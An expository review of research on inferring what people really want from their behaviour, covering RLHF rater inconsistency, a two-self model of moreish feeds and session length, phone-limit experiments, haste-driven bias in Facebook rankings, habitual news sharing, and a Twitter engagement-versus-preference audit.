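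Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, avoid payments by giving more weight to raters whose earlier reports turned out to be accurate. They prove that raters then report honestly, and that the method's average extra loss, compared with following the most accurate rater, shrinks towards zero over time. With the median, this extra loss doesn't shrink, because the median never gives the most accurate rater full control. Their method suits questions that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road is congested, but sensors can't settle whether an answer should be 4 sentences long or 9.

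### Do raters misreport?

There is little direct evidence that raters misreport to steer language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters could gain by doing so, and Sun and colleagues simulate it, but neither paper observes real raters. Hao and Duan cite examples from other settings, where weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain and some Amazon Mechanical Turk workers lie in screening questions to get better-paid tasks. The workers aren't trying to influence the result. Forecasters may want more influence, as Hao and Duan suggest, but they may also exaggerate because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine.

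The closest evidence is from the ultimatum game experiments, in which people changed their answers to teach an AI to be fair. This shows that some people will slant training data to get the model they want. But those participants knew their own answers would train the AI. A single rater among thousands may see little point in slanting their answers, and hired raters may not care how the model turns out.

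Inconsistent answers are better documented than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. They studied two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A strategyproof rule can't fix this, because these raters have no settled preference to report honestly. Removing them could also make strategic misreporting worse, since a rater who exaggerates by always choosing the same kind of answer would look consistent and pass the filter.

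## Sessions that last longer than the user wants

People who scroll for too long often think they should stop but carry on anyway, unlike some inconsistent raters, who have no settled opinion to report. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these people to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

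The paper assumes that the platform, like the host, only wants to please its users. Even so, the platform makes them worse off if it treats the time they spend on it as a measure of what they want.

### Two systems in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while system 2 looks ahead and weighs the whole visit against other ways to spend the time. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so they judge a visit by what the person would have decided in advance.

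The user sees posts or videos one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2's interest continues.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this "moreishness".

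Once system 2 loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as system 2 is interested. The user always sees one item, then a second interesting one with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Each is worth v̄ − W after subtracting the value of the time. Impulse does no harm in this phase, because system 2 would have continued anyway.

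The second phase begins only if the last interesting item also appealed to system 1, which has probability p. A second unwanted item follows with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). Each one costs the user W. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 knows these averages and opens the app only if the expected utility is not negative.

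Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The first phase then lasts ten items on average and is worth 5. The rest of the session depends on p.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | None, as the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, sessions would grow from 10 items to 15 and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. This could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

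Real users may not quit so cleanly. In a second version of the model, system 2's interest fades gradually, and the user plans to leave earlier as p rises. Session length then increases for a while, drops suddenly, and increases again. A user who underestimates p may also keep visiting when visits leave them worse off. At p = 0.85 a visit is worth about −0.7, but someone who believes p is 0.8 expects to gain 1.

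### Longer sessions that help the user

Sessions can also lengthen because people stay interested for longer. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.923, the first phase grows from ten items to 13. The average session is again 14 items long, but it is worth 5.5 to the user, compared with only 1 when p rose to 0.8 instead.

Recording every session's length instead of the average doesn't solve this problem. The two phases follow the same kind of probability distribution, so swapping the values of p and q leaves the mix of short and long sessions unchanged. Users want ten of the 11 items in an average session when q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, but only two when the values are swapped. The platform can't infer v̄ from these records either, because v̄ affects whether people visit but not how long they stay. If v̄ is 1.5 in the first case and 6 in the second, users visit in both cases, but a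 visit is worth 4 in the first and 1 in the second. As with the skipped songs, a larger sample would not help the platform distinguish the two cases.

### The content manifold

A platform controls p, q and v̄ only indirectly, by choosing features it can observe, such as a video's topic and length. Each choice produces a combination of the three numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach its "content manifold". Whether longer sessions are good for users depends on the shape of this set.

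For example, content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, with W and q as before. Making the content more moreish then raises the user's utility from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5. Beyond that point the unwanted items outweigh the extra enjoyment, and utility falls to zero at p ≈ 0.9, where sessions average almost 19 items. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.9, which would leave its users worse off than at p = 0.5, as would avoiding moreish content entirely.

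The paper proves that if the content with the longest sessions is not the best for users, either it has a higher p than the best content, or it has a higher q but a lower v̄. The second case can happen even if nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a short repair guide takes two videos, each worth 3, while a padded version takes five, each worth 1.4. With W = 1 and p = 0, the short guide is worth 4 to the user and the padded one 2, but the padded one has longer sessions.

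Session length is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p never exceeds 0.1, v̄ stays within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content has ten-item sessions, the paper's bound implies that users lose at most 1.2 out of a possible 5 or so when a platform maximises session length. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. However, a platform can't tell from session lengths whether its content is of this kind.

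### Telling the cases apart

System 2 decides whether to visit, so the number of visitors is better evidence of value than session length. Suppose people have different things to do with their time, so W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the population, while v̄ is still 1.5 for everyone. The table compares the two ways of lengthening sessions from 11 items to 14.

| Content | Session length | Share of people who visit | Items viewed per person in the population |
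|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 11 | 86% | 9.5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 57% | 8.0 |
| Interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.923) | 14 | 89% | 12.5 |

A platform that looked only at visitors' sessions would rate both changes equally successful. If it also counted the people who stayed away, it would find that the more moreish content had driven many people away and reduced total viewing.

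This test relies on people opening the app deliberately. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalises the model but keeps a similar assumption, that system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. But people also open apps out of habit. In a survey of smartphone users by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, over 70% often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up.

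Habit also makes it hard to interpret how soon people return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that on one platform, the median time before people came back was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. The longer sessions may have been more valuable, or people with a stronger habit may have both stayed longer and come back sooner.

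Platforms could also survey people about their sessions, but comparing long sessions with short ones wouldn't show whether a change to the feed had made visits worse. In the example with p = 0.8, nine-item sessions are worth −0.3 on average and thirty-item sessions are worth 4.4. Very long sessions are more likely to come from lasting interest than from a long run of impulses, because q is larger than p. The people with the longest sessions would therefore report being the happiest, even though raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 had reduced the average value of a visit from 4 to 1. To detect that loss, the platform would have to show different versions of the feed to random groups of users and compare the groups' satisfaction.

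A more direct question is how long people had wanted to stay. If they wanted ten items and viewed 14, the four extra items imply that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against aiming to minimise this unwanted time, since a platform with no visitors would score perfectly.

### Autoplay, breaks and menus

In the model, autoplay raises p because it gives people fewer chances to stop and think, and a reminder to take a break lowers p. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item that has little value and little appeal to system 1 but doesn't reduce system 2's interest in the feed. They also prove that mixing two kinds of content averages their values of p, q and v̄, so the effect of adding breaks is easy to calculate.

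Suppose one item in ten is a break, which takes as long as a video, has no value or appeal, and never ends the user's interest. With p = 0.8, this lowers the overall p to 0.72 and raises the value of a visit from 1 to 1.3. With p = 0.5, the same breaks lower the value of a visit from 4 to 3.1, because they mostly interrupt people who still want to watch. If many people leave as soon as they see a break, the content is probably moreish.

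In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 38 regular Netflix users in the United States turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days while 38 others left it on. Turning it off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17 minutes, but did not change the time between sessions. A fall in p would produce this pattern, but autoplay also saves people the effort of pressing a button, and participants were split on whether its effects outweighed its benefits. The researchers excluded people who had already turned autoplay off, probably including some of those who disliked it most.

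*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 YouTube users in the United States. Autoplay and recommendations mainly made them feel less in control of their viewing, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. Someone who searches or makes a playlist has already decided what to watch, so the answers fit the idea that system 2 makes its choices in advance.

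A break meant to end a session can prolong it if it is entertaining. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign in which a large Chinese video platform promoted short videos of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform promoted them between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen group of users, about 18% of whom saw one, compared with 2% of other users. Late-night use in the group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The paper argues that the videos revealed a demand for celebrity content that the recommender had not been meeting. That may be true, but the evidence is increased use, which could also mean that users found it harder to stop.

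*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes how platforms can themselves benefit from offering breaks. In its model, extended use depletes users' interest, so a well-timed break can increase long-term engagement.

Offering a choice of videos instead of playing the next one also has mixed effects. More options give system 2 a better selection, but each one is another chance to tempt system 1. If each video has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, a menu of five has a 67% chance of containing at least one that does. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the menu size that produces the longest sessions tends to be larger than the size that is best for the user, though they also construct an exception.

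### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates how much of people's screen time is unwanted, which the two-self model doesn't establish. The estimate comes from an experiment on 1,933 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts in spring 2020. An app recorded how long the participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

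The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. They offered a quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Setting limits was optional, and new limits took effect the next day.

| Treatment and period | Change in use per day |
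|---|---|
| Bonus, during the three paid weeks | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, in the next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, in the three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Time limits, over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

The bonus still had an effect after the payments ended, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. The time limits are evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who expected to choose well tomorrow would have no reason to restrict tomorrow's choices. About 89% of people with the tool set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. But the surveys had guided people through setting the limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

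They then combined the two treatments to estimate how strong the temptation was. A price of $2.50 an hour had reduced use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits reduced it by about 24 minutes in their first three weeks. If each minute of reduction takes the same amount of money, temptation has the same effect as a payment of

$2.50 × 24.3/56 ≈ $1.09 per hour

for using the apps. This assumes that the limits removed all temptation. If they removed only part of it, the true figure is higher.

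Habit makes the long-run effect larger. The researchers estimate that an extra minute of use a day adds 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and smaller amounts later, for a total of about 0.49. Those additional minutes also strengthen the habit, so the original minute eventually becomes 1/(1 − 0.49), or almost two. Without self-control problems, people would therefore use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31% reduction.

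The 22 minutes are a measured effect, but the 48 minutes depend on the model of habit. That model predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as people's habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. People also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, so the limits freed up less time than the main result suggests.

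The averages also hide large differences between people. In a policy brief on the same experiment, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so the figures may differ today.

The participants predicted their own behaviour fairly well, as the two-self model requires. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by only about 4%. But the researchers' model implies that people underestimate the temptation itself by about 25%, so some may be making visits they would avoid if they knew how long they would stay.

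### Which self counts

All these estimates of unwanted time assume that a person's judgement in advance is right and the later impulse is wrong. One could object that the wish to keep watching an enjoyable video at midnight is as real a preference as the earlier plan to be asleep by eleven. People may also underestimate how much they will enjoy something when they plan, or say they should use their phone less because they think that is the respectable answer.

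The numbers depend heavily on this assumption. In the example with p = 0.8, the four unwanted items lower the visit's value by 4 because the model assigns them no value. If each provides 0.6 of enjoyment that ought to count, the visit is worth 3.4 instead of 1. If each provides more than 1, the user gains from staying longer, because the items are better than the alternative.

Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that system 2 can value the pleasure of a silly video, and their example in which more moreish content is also more enjoyable allows for this. The model leaves out only the enjoyment that the person would not consider worth the time if they chose in advance.

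The phone experiment gives some support to this reply. Participants not only said they wanted to use their phones less, but also gave up money for time limits and kept them for weeks. The tool let them opt out of the limits permanently, but only about 4% did. Afterwards, people in both treatment groups were less likely to report using their phone for longer than they intended. So for many participants, the judgements before and after were consistent, and both conflicted with the impulse in between.

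But the gains in well-being were small. The bonus raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero. In the first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phone the right amount. It is therefore much safer to assume that system 2 reflects what a person wants when they pay for a time limit and keep it than when they merely have long sessions.

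Even people who set limits often "snoozed" them to get more time. The limits were strict enough to cut use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because of snoozing. A snooze could be an impulse or a sensible exception to a plan that was too strict, such as when a friend needs a reply.

The researchers had varied how long people had to wait before a snooze took effect, from no delay to 20 minutes, and had not let some people snooze at all. In their policy brief, they reason that temptation may fade quickly, so a choice about what to do in a few minutes should be closer to what the person really wants. If a two-minute wait prevented most snoozes, that would suggest those snoozes were impulsive. But a wait is also a nuisance, so it might put off someone with a good reason to continue. Allcott and colleagues are analysing the differences between these groups in a separate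 paper.

Even judged by system 2's preferences, people can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. The user in the example with p = 0.8 overuses the app but gains from each visit. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

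The brief also applies the idea to individual features, calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if it makes them want to spend more time on the app in future. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so usage data alone can't distinguish them. The distinction could matter in court, where thousands of lawsuits accuse platforms of addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the first of these cases to reach trial.

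Much of the legislation is about children, and the test may not work for them. The experiment included only adults, and Allcott and colleagues warn that adolescents may not yet have well-formed preferences about how much social media is good for them in the long run. A designer who wanted to follow a teenager's system 2 preferences might have to ask someone else, such as a parent, what those preferences would be.

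## Automatic and deliberate choices on Facebook

Impulse can affect which posts people click on as well as how long they keep scrolling. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied the role of impulse in prejudice, because psychologists have found that people favour their own group more in snap decisions than in slow ones. They hypothesised that an algorithm infers users' preferences less accurately when it learns from more automatic behaviour. Like the two-self model, the paper treats deliberate choices as the person's true preferences, but only for convenience, since nobody can be certain what those are.

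### How haste could mislead an algorithm

In the paper's model, a person clicks on a post by a member of their own group with a probability that depends only on the post's utility u. For a post by anyone else (an "out-group" post), the probability is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b)))

where b measures bias and is larger when people act automatically. Suppose a post has a utility of 2. If someone in the user's own group wrote it, the user clicks 88% of the time. If someone else wrote it, the user clicks 82% of the time when choosing carefully (b = 0.25) and 73% of the time in a hurry (b = 0.5). An algorithm that ignored b would infer a utility of 1.5 from the careful clicks and 1 from the hurried ones, so its error would be twice as large.

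The formula gives odd results for posts that people dislike. At a utility of −2, the hurried user clicks on 27% of out-group posts but only 12% of own-group posts. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the utility would avoid this, and the hypothesis doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Ranking can also turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose users click on 19% of own-group posts and 18% of out-group posts, and the algorithm has no other data that distinguishes the posts. It will then rank every own-group post above every out-group post.

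### Choosing films against the clock

In the first lab experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films to watch from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned recommender's name, such as "Darnell P." or "Meredith H.", that suggested a race and gender. The researchers told one group that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They told the other group that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty. The first group took 3.8 minutes on average and the second took 5.7, so most of the pressure came from the clock and the instructions, not the limit itself.

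The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for people whose choices they had left out of the training data. A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men. The table shows how much people and algorithms favoured films whose recommender shared the participant's race or gender.

| Experiment | Condition | Gap in people's choices (percentage points) | Gap in the algorithm's ranking (slots) |
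|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| First | Rushed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The first experiment supports the hypothesis for both the choices and the rankings. In the second, rushing did not make the men's choices more biased, and neither gap in choices was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on their rushed choices favoured own-group films more than the other algorithm did.

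Agan and colleagues point out that algorithms average over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. That could explain why the rankings showed a bias that was too small to detect in the choices. It doesn't explain why the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased when the rushed choices weren't. An algorithm trained on data from about 270 people might have picked up a chance difference between own-group and out-group films and applied it to every ranking. The significance tests on the rankings treat the trained algorithm as fixed, so they can't rule this out.

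A third experiment showed films to 757 white men, either in random order or in the order produced by the rushed algorithm. The algorithm put own-group films about eight slots higher, as big a boost as it gave to a participant's favourite genre. The gap in people's choices rose from 0.9 percentage points to 3.6, because people tend to choose from the top of a list. A service that kept learning from these choices would get seemingly stronger evidence for the bias.

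### Two Facebook algorithms

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts, many of them by friends, while People You May Know suggests new friends. Agan and colleagues expected people to react to posts more automatically than they add friends. They surveyed 300 people, who on all nine measures reported deliberating more about adding friends than about reacting to posts. The largest difference, about half a standard deviation, was in how carefully people considered the decision.

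In 2020, 662 Facebook users in the United States shared their screens with a researcher over Zoom. They scrolled through the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated each post that came from a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The researcher noted each poster's apparent race without telling the participant. Of these users, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions, but rated only how familiar each person was, not whether they wanted to add them. The researchers repeated the study with about 200 people in India, where they grouped people by religion, which they judged from names.

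American participants wanted to see posts by people of their own race about as much as other posts. But among posts they rated equally, News Feed ranked own-race posts 1.19 slots higher on average. Posts also ranked 1.69 slots higher for each standard deviation increase in a participant's rating, so the own-race difference was about 70% as large.

| Sample | Own-group advantage in News Feed (slots) | Own-group advantage in People You May Know (slots) |
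|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 ± 0.41 | −0.24 ± 0.43 |
| United States, weighted to match the population | 1.19 ± 0.81 | 0.35 ± 0.87 |
| India | 1.11 ± 0.78 | 0.15 ± 0.68 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Every News Feed gap is statistically significant, and none of the gaps in friend suggestions is.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that Muslim friends' posts are "much lower" in a Hindu user's feed, but the gap is only about one place in 60. The gap raised a post's chance of reaching the top ten from about 17% to 19% in the United States and had no significant effect in India.

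The study didn't detect a gap in friend suggestions, but this doesn't prove that the gap there is smaller than in News Feed. If we treat the two estimates in each row as independent, they differ significantly only in the first row. The American participants were 27 years old on average, about two-thirds were women, and about 40% were Asian. After weighting to correct for this, the results are less precise, and the gap in friend suggestions could be as large as the one in News Feed.

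### Other differences between the two products

News Feed might favour posts by relatives, who are usually of the same race as the user. Agan and colleagues checked this with 120 participants who said how they knew each post's author, and found a gap of about 1.2 slots among posts by people outside the family. This check doesn't address the possibility that people also have closer friends within their own race and deliberately comment more on those friends' posts.

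Participants could also have hidden a preference for their own group when they rated posts. The researchers hadn't mentioned race, and none of the 50 participants they asked could guess what the study was about. The researchers also argue that participants who hid their preferences would have hidden them for friend suggestions too. This second argument is weak, because people have little reason to lie about whether a face is familiar. Familiarity is also a poor measure of what people want, since a user may recognise a former colleague without wanting to add them.

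The two algorithms may also learn from different data. For example, friend suggestions could depend heavily on mutual friends, so recent clicks would bias them less. The audit also compares only the order of the first 60 items, so it would miss any bias in Facebook's choice of whom to suggest. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate automaticity and that they can't know how Facebook's algorithms work.

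The audit also provides little direct evidence that users' own behaviour was biased. Among about 100 participants, 59.9% of the posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on were by people of their own race. The paper contrasts this with 44.7% of the posts they most wanted to see and 50.5% of the top ten posts in their feeds. But own-race authors wrote 60.1% of all recorded posts by people, so the recent interactions match the overall mix. The two lower figures may include posts by companies, which would make them hard to compare with the 59.9%.

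### Sharing out of habit

A countdown clock makes people choose automatically for a few minutes, but years of using a platform can make them do so permanently. Psychologists describe a habit as a response triggered by a familiar cue, with little regard for the result. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) tested whether people share news this way. In four online studies, 2,476 people each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts and decided whether to share them. They also rated statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically", which gave each person a habit score.

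In the first study, with 200 people, those with strong habits shared 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones. Those with weak habits shared 15% and 6%. People with weak habits were therefore 2.5 times as likely to share a true headline as a false one, but people with strong habits were only 1.1 times as likely. If these figures are right, a share by a habitual user is almost no evidence that they care about accuracy. In the third study, people with strong habits also shared more headlines that conflicted with their own politics, 16% compared with 3% for people with weak habits.

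The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025) reanalysed the second study and found that its percentages were predictions from a statistical model. The "weak habit" figures were for someone with a habit score of 0.87, below the scale's minimum of 1. The model can also exaggerate differences in judgement between people who share a lot and people who share little. The report instead measured how often each person made the right decision, either sharing a true headline or not sharing a false one. This rate was only 3.6 percentage points lower at the highest possible habit score than at the lowest.

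Transparent Replications found many of the same problems in the first and third studies. Ceylan and colleagues reply that the predictions barely change at a score of 1 and that they have replicated the results many times.

The fourth study, which had fewer of these problems, changed the rewards for sharing. Its 601 participants first made decisions about 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, another earned points for the reverse, and a third earned nothing. Everyone then judged 16 new headlines as they normally would on Facebook, knowing they could no longer earn points.

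| Group | True and false headlines shared in training | True and false headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | 72% and 26% | 66% and 24% |
| Rewarded for misinformation | 48% and 43% | 54% and 33% |
| No rewards | 45% and 19% | 40% and 24% |

Ceylan and colleagues conclude that the rewards had built habits. The accuracy group kept behaving in much the same way after the rewards stopped. But in the misinformation group, the gap in sharing between true and false headlines grew from 5 percentage points to 21, larger than the 16-point gap in the group that never had rewards. The misinformation group kept sharing more headlines overall, but didn't keep the pattern that had earned them points. The accuracy group may also have become better at spotting false headlines after 80 rounds of feedback, which would be a skill rather than a habit. The test came straight after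 the training, so it can't show how long either effect lasts.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring preferences

After the training, all three groups rated the importance of sharing truthful information at about 6.5 out of 7 on average. A recommender trained on their shares would infer that the groups had different tastes. It could predict each group's behaviour well and still be wrong about what its members wanted.

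Kleinberg and Mullainathan call inferring the mental state behind behaviour an "inversion problem". Better predictions don't solve it, as their example of the smart pantry and its Doritos showed.

Another of their examples is baseball's strike zone, which the rules define as a rectangle but umpires tend to call as a shorter, wider oval. An algorithm trained on umpires' calls would learn the oval, and the better it predicted the calls, the more closely it would copy the umpires' mistakes. Anyone can check the calls against the rule book, but no rule book defines what a person wants from a feed, so designers need other evidence.

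Sometimes that evidence is easy to record. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Someone training an algorithm on their diagnoses could correct for this by recording how long each radiologist had been working, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no medical algorithm that corrects for it.

### What designers would collect

For feeds, both papers propose collecting two kinds of data. The first is the small survey of users' wishes mentioned earlier, which could use ratings like those in the Facebook audit. Suppose users rate own-group and out-group posts equally but click on 19% of own-group posts and 18% of out-group posts. The platform could then add one percentage point to its predicted click rate for every out-group post. It wouldn't need to decide in advance which groups to check, because it could learn the correction from any features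 that predict the gap between ratings and clicks.

This correction assumes that the ratings themselves are unbiased. If users prefer posts by their own group but are too embarrassed to admit it, the platform will overcorrect. It must also decide how many clicks a point on a seven-point scale is worth.

The second kind of data covers several behaviours, with a measure of how automatic each one is. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about their behaviour on platforms such as TikTok, Netflix and Amazon, and found that people consider some actions much more carefully than others on the same platform. A designer could compare the bias in a quick behaviour with the bias in a slower one to estimate how people would behave if they deliberated fully.

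But that estimate depends on an assumption about how people choose. Suppose a survey scores automaticity from 0 (fully deliberate) to 1. Pausing on a post scores 0.9, and users pause on own-group posts 6 percentage points more often than on other posts. Commenting scores 0.6, and the gap there is 4 points. If the gap shrinks linearly with automaticity, it reaches zero when automaticity does, so users have no deliberate preference for their own group. If the gap stays at 4 points below 0.6, users have a deliberate preference of that size. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, but the platform should correct the bias completely in the first case and only partly in the second.

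Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that the data can show how bias changes across the behaviours a platform records, but that going beyond this range takes a mathematical model of automaticity. Psychologists have mostly not developed such models, because their theories tend to predict that haste increases bias, but not by how much.

Different behaviours may also express different wishes. Someone might comment on a cousin's dull holiday photos to be polite, and pause on a stranger's argument out of curiosity. The difference between what people comment on and what they pause on would then have little to do with how automatic each behaviour is. The film experiments avoided this problem by varying the time pressure on a single kind of choice. A platform could do something similar by adding a short delay before some randomly chosen users can react to a post, though the delay might also discourage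 people who had already thought about their reaction.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones in situations where people have had plenty of practice. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest that algorithms could act as "thought partners" that help people work out what their most considered choices would be. The algorithm would then have less to infer, but it might also influence what people decide they want.

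Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that even a partial correction can be valuable, and give the example of search engines. People are more likely to click on results near the top of the page, even when a lower one answers their question better. Engineers were able to use click data to improve rankings because researchers had measured this "position bias" separately, in eye-tracking studies. To correct a feed for haste, designers would need a similar measurement of how much haste changes what people click on, but the two film experiments gave conflicting answers.

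## Feeds ranked by what people say they want

A platform that doesn't know how much haste distorts people's clicks could ask them which posts they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared people's answers with what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose. In 2023, that algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes.

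### Twitter's choices and users' answers

Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 regular Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-based timeline. The researchers also collected each person's chronological timeline, meaning the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both timelines mixed in random order and said whether each one was political, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. More than half of the participants took part more than once, so the study covers 1,730 pairs of timelines.

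The researchers scored a "yes" to the last question as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. On average, tweets from the engagement timeline scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological timeline, where a standard deviation measures how much the average score varied between users. But the political tweets in the engagement timeline scored 0.18 standard deviations lower.

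| Tweets | Timeline | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Chronological | 63% | 13% |
| All | Engagement | 65% | 13% |
| Political | Chronological | 60% | 16% |
| Political | Engagement | 56% | 22% |

The two timelines contained about the same number of political tweets, so the engagement algorithm must have done better overall because it chose better non-political tweets. The audit therefore doesn't support the general claim that ranking by engagement gives people things they don't want. Even among the political tweets the algorithm chose, participants wanted more than half.

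Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% expressed some anger in the engagement timeline, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Tweets in the engagement timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to their authors' political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about their own political opponents. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

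Milli and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked the political tweets because of this anger and hostility. That is plausible, but the two kinds of timeline also showed tweets from different sources. News organisations such as Reuters and the *New York Times* dominated the chronological timelines, while political commentators were more common in the engagement timelines. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement timelines, about 8% of the tweets there, compared with 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the timelines came from a decision by the company rather than from ranking by engagement.

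Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement timeline than with the chronological one. The audit didn't record anyone's behaviour, and the extension hid the page while it collected the tweets. The extra time may have gone to the political tweets people said they didn't want, or to the non-political tweets, which they liked.

### Re-ranking tweets by the answers

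Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. They took the roughly 18 different tweets the person had rated and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In another version, they subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards its author's political opponents. A hostile tweet that the person wanted still scored 0.5, above any tweet they were indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets that would otherwise have tied.

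The table shows how each timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
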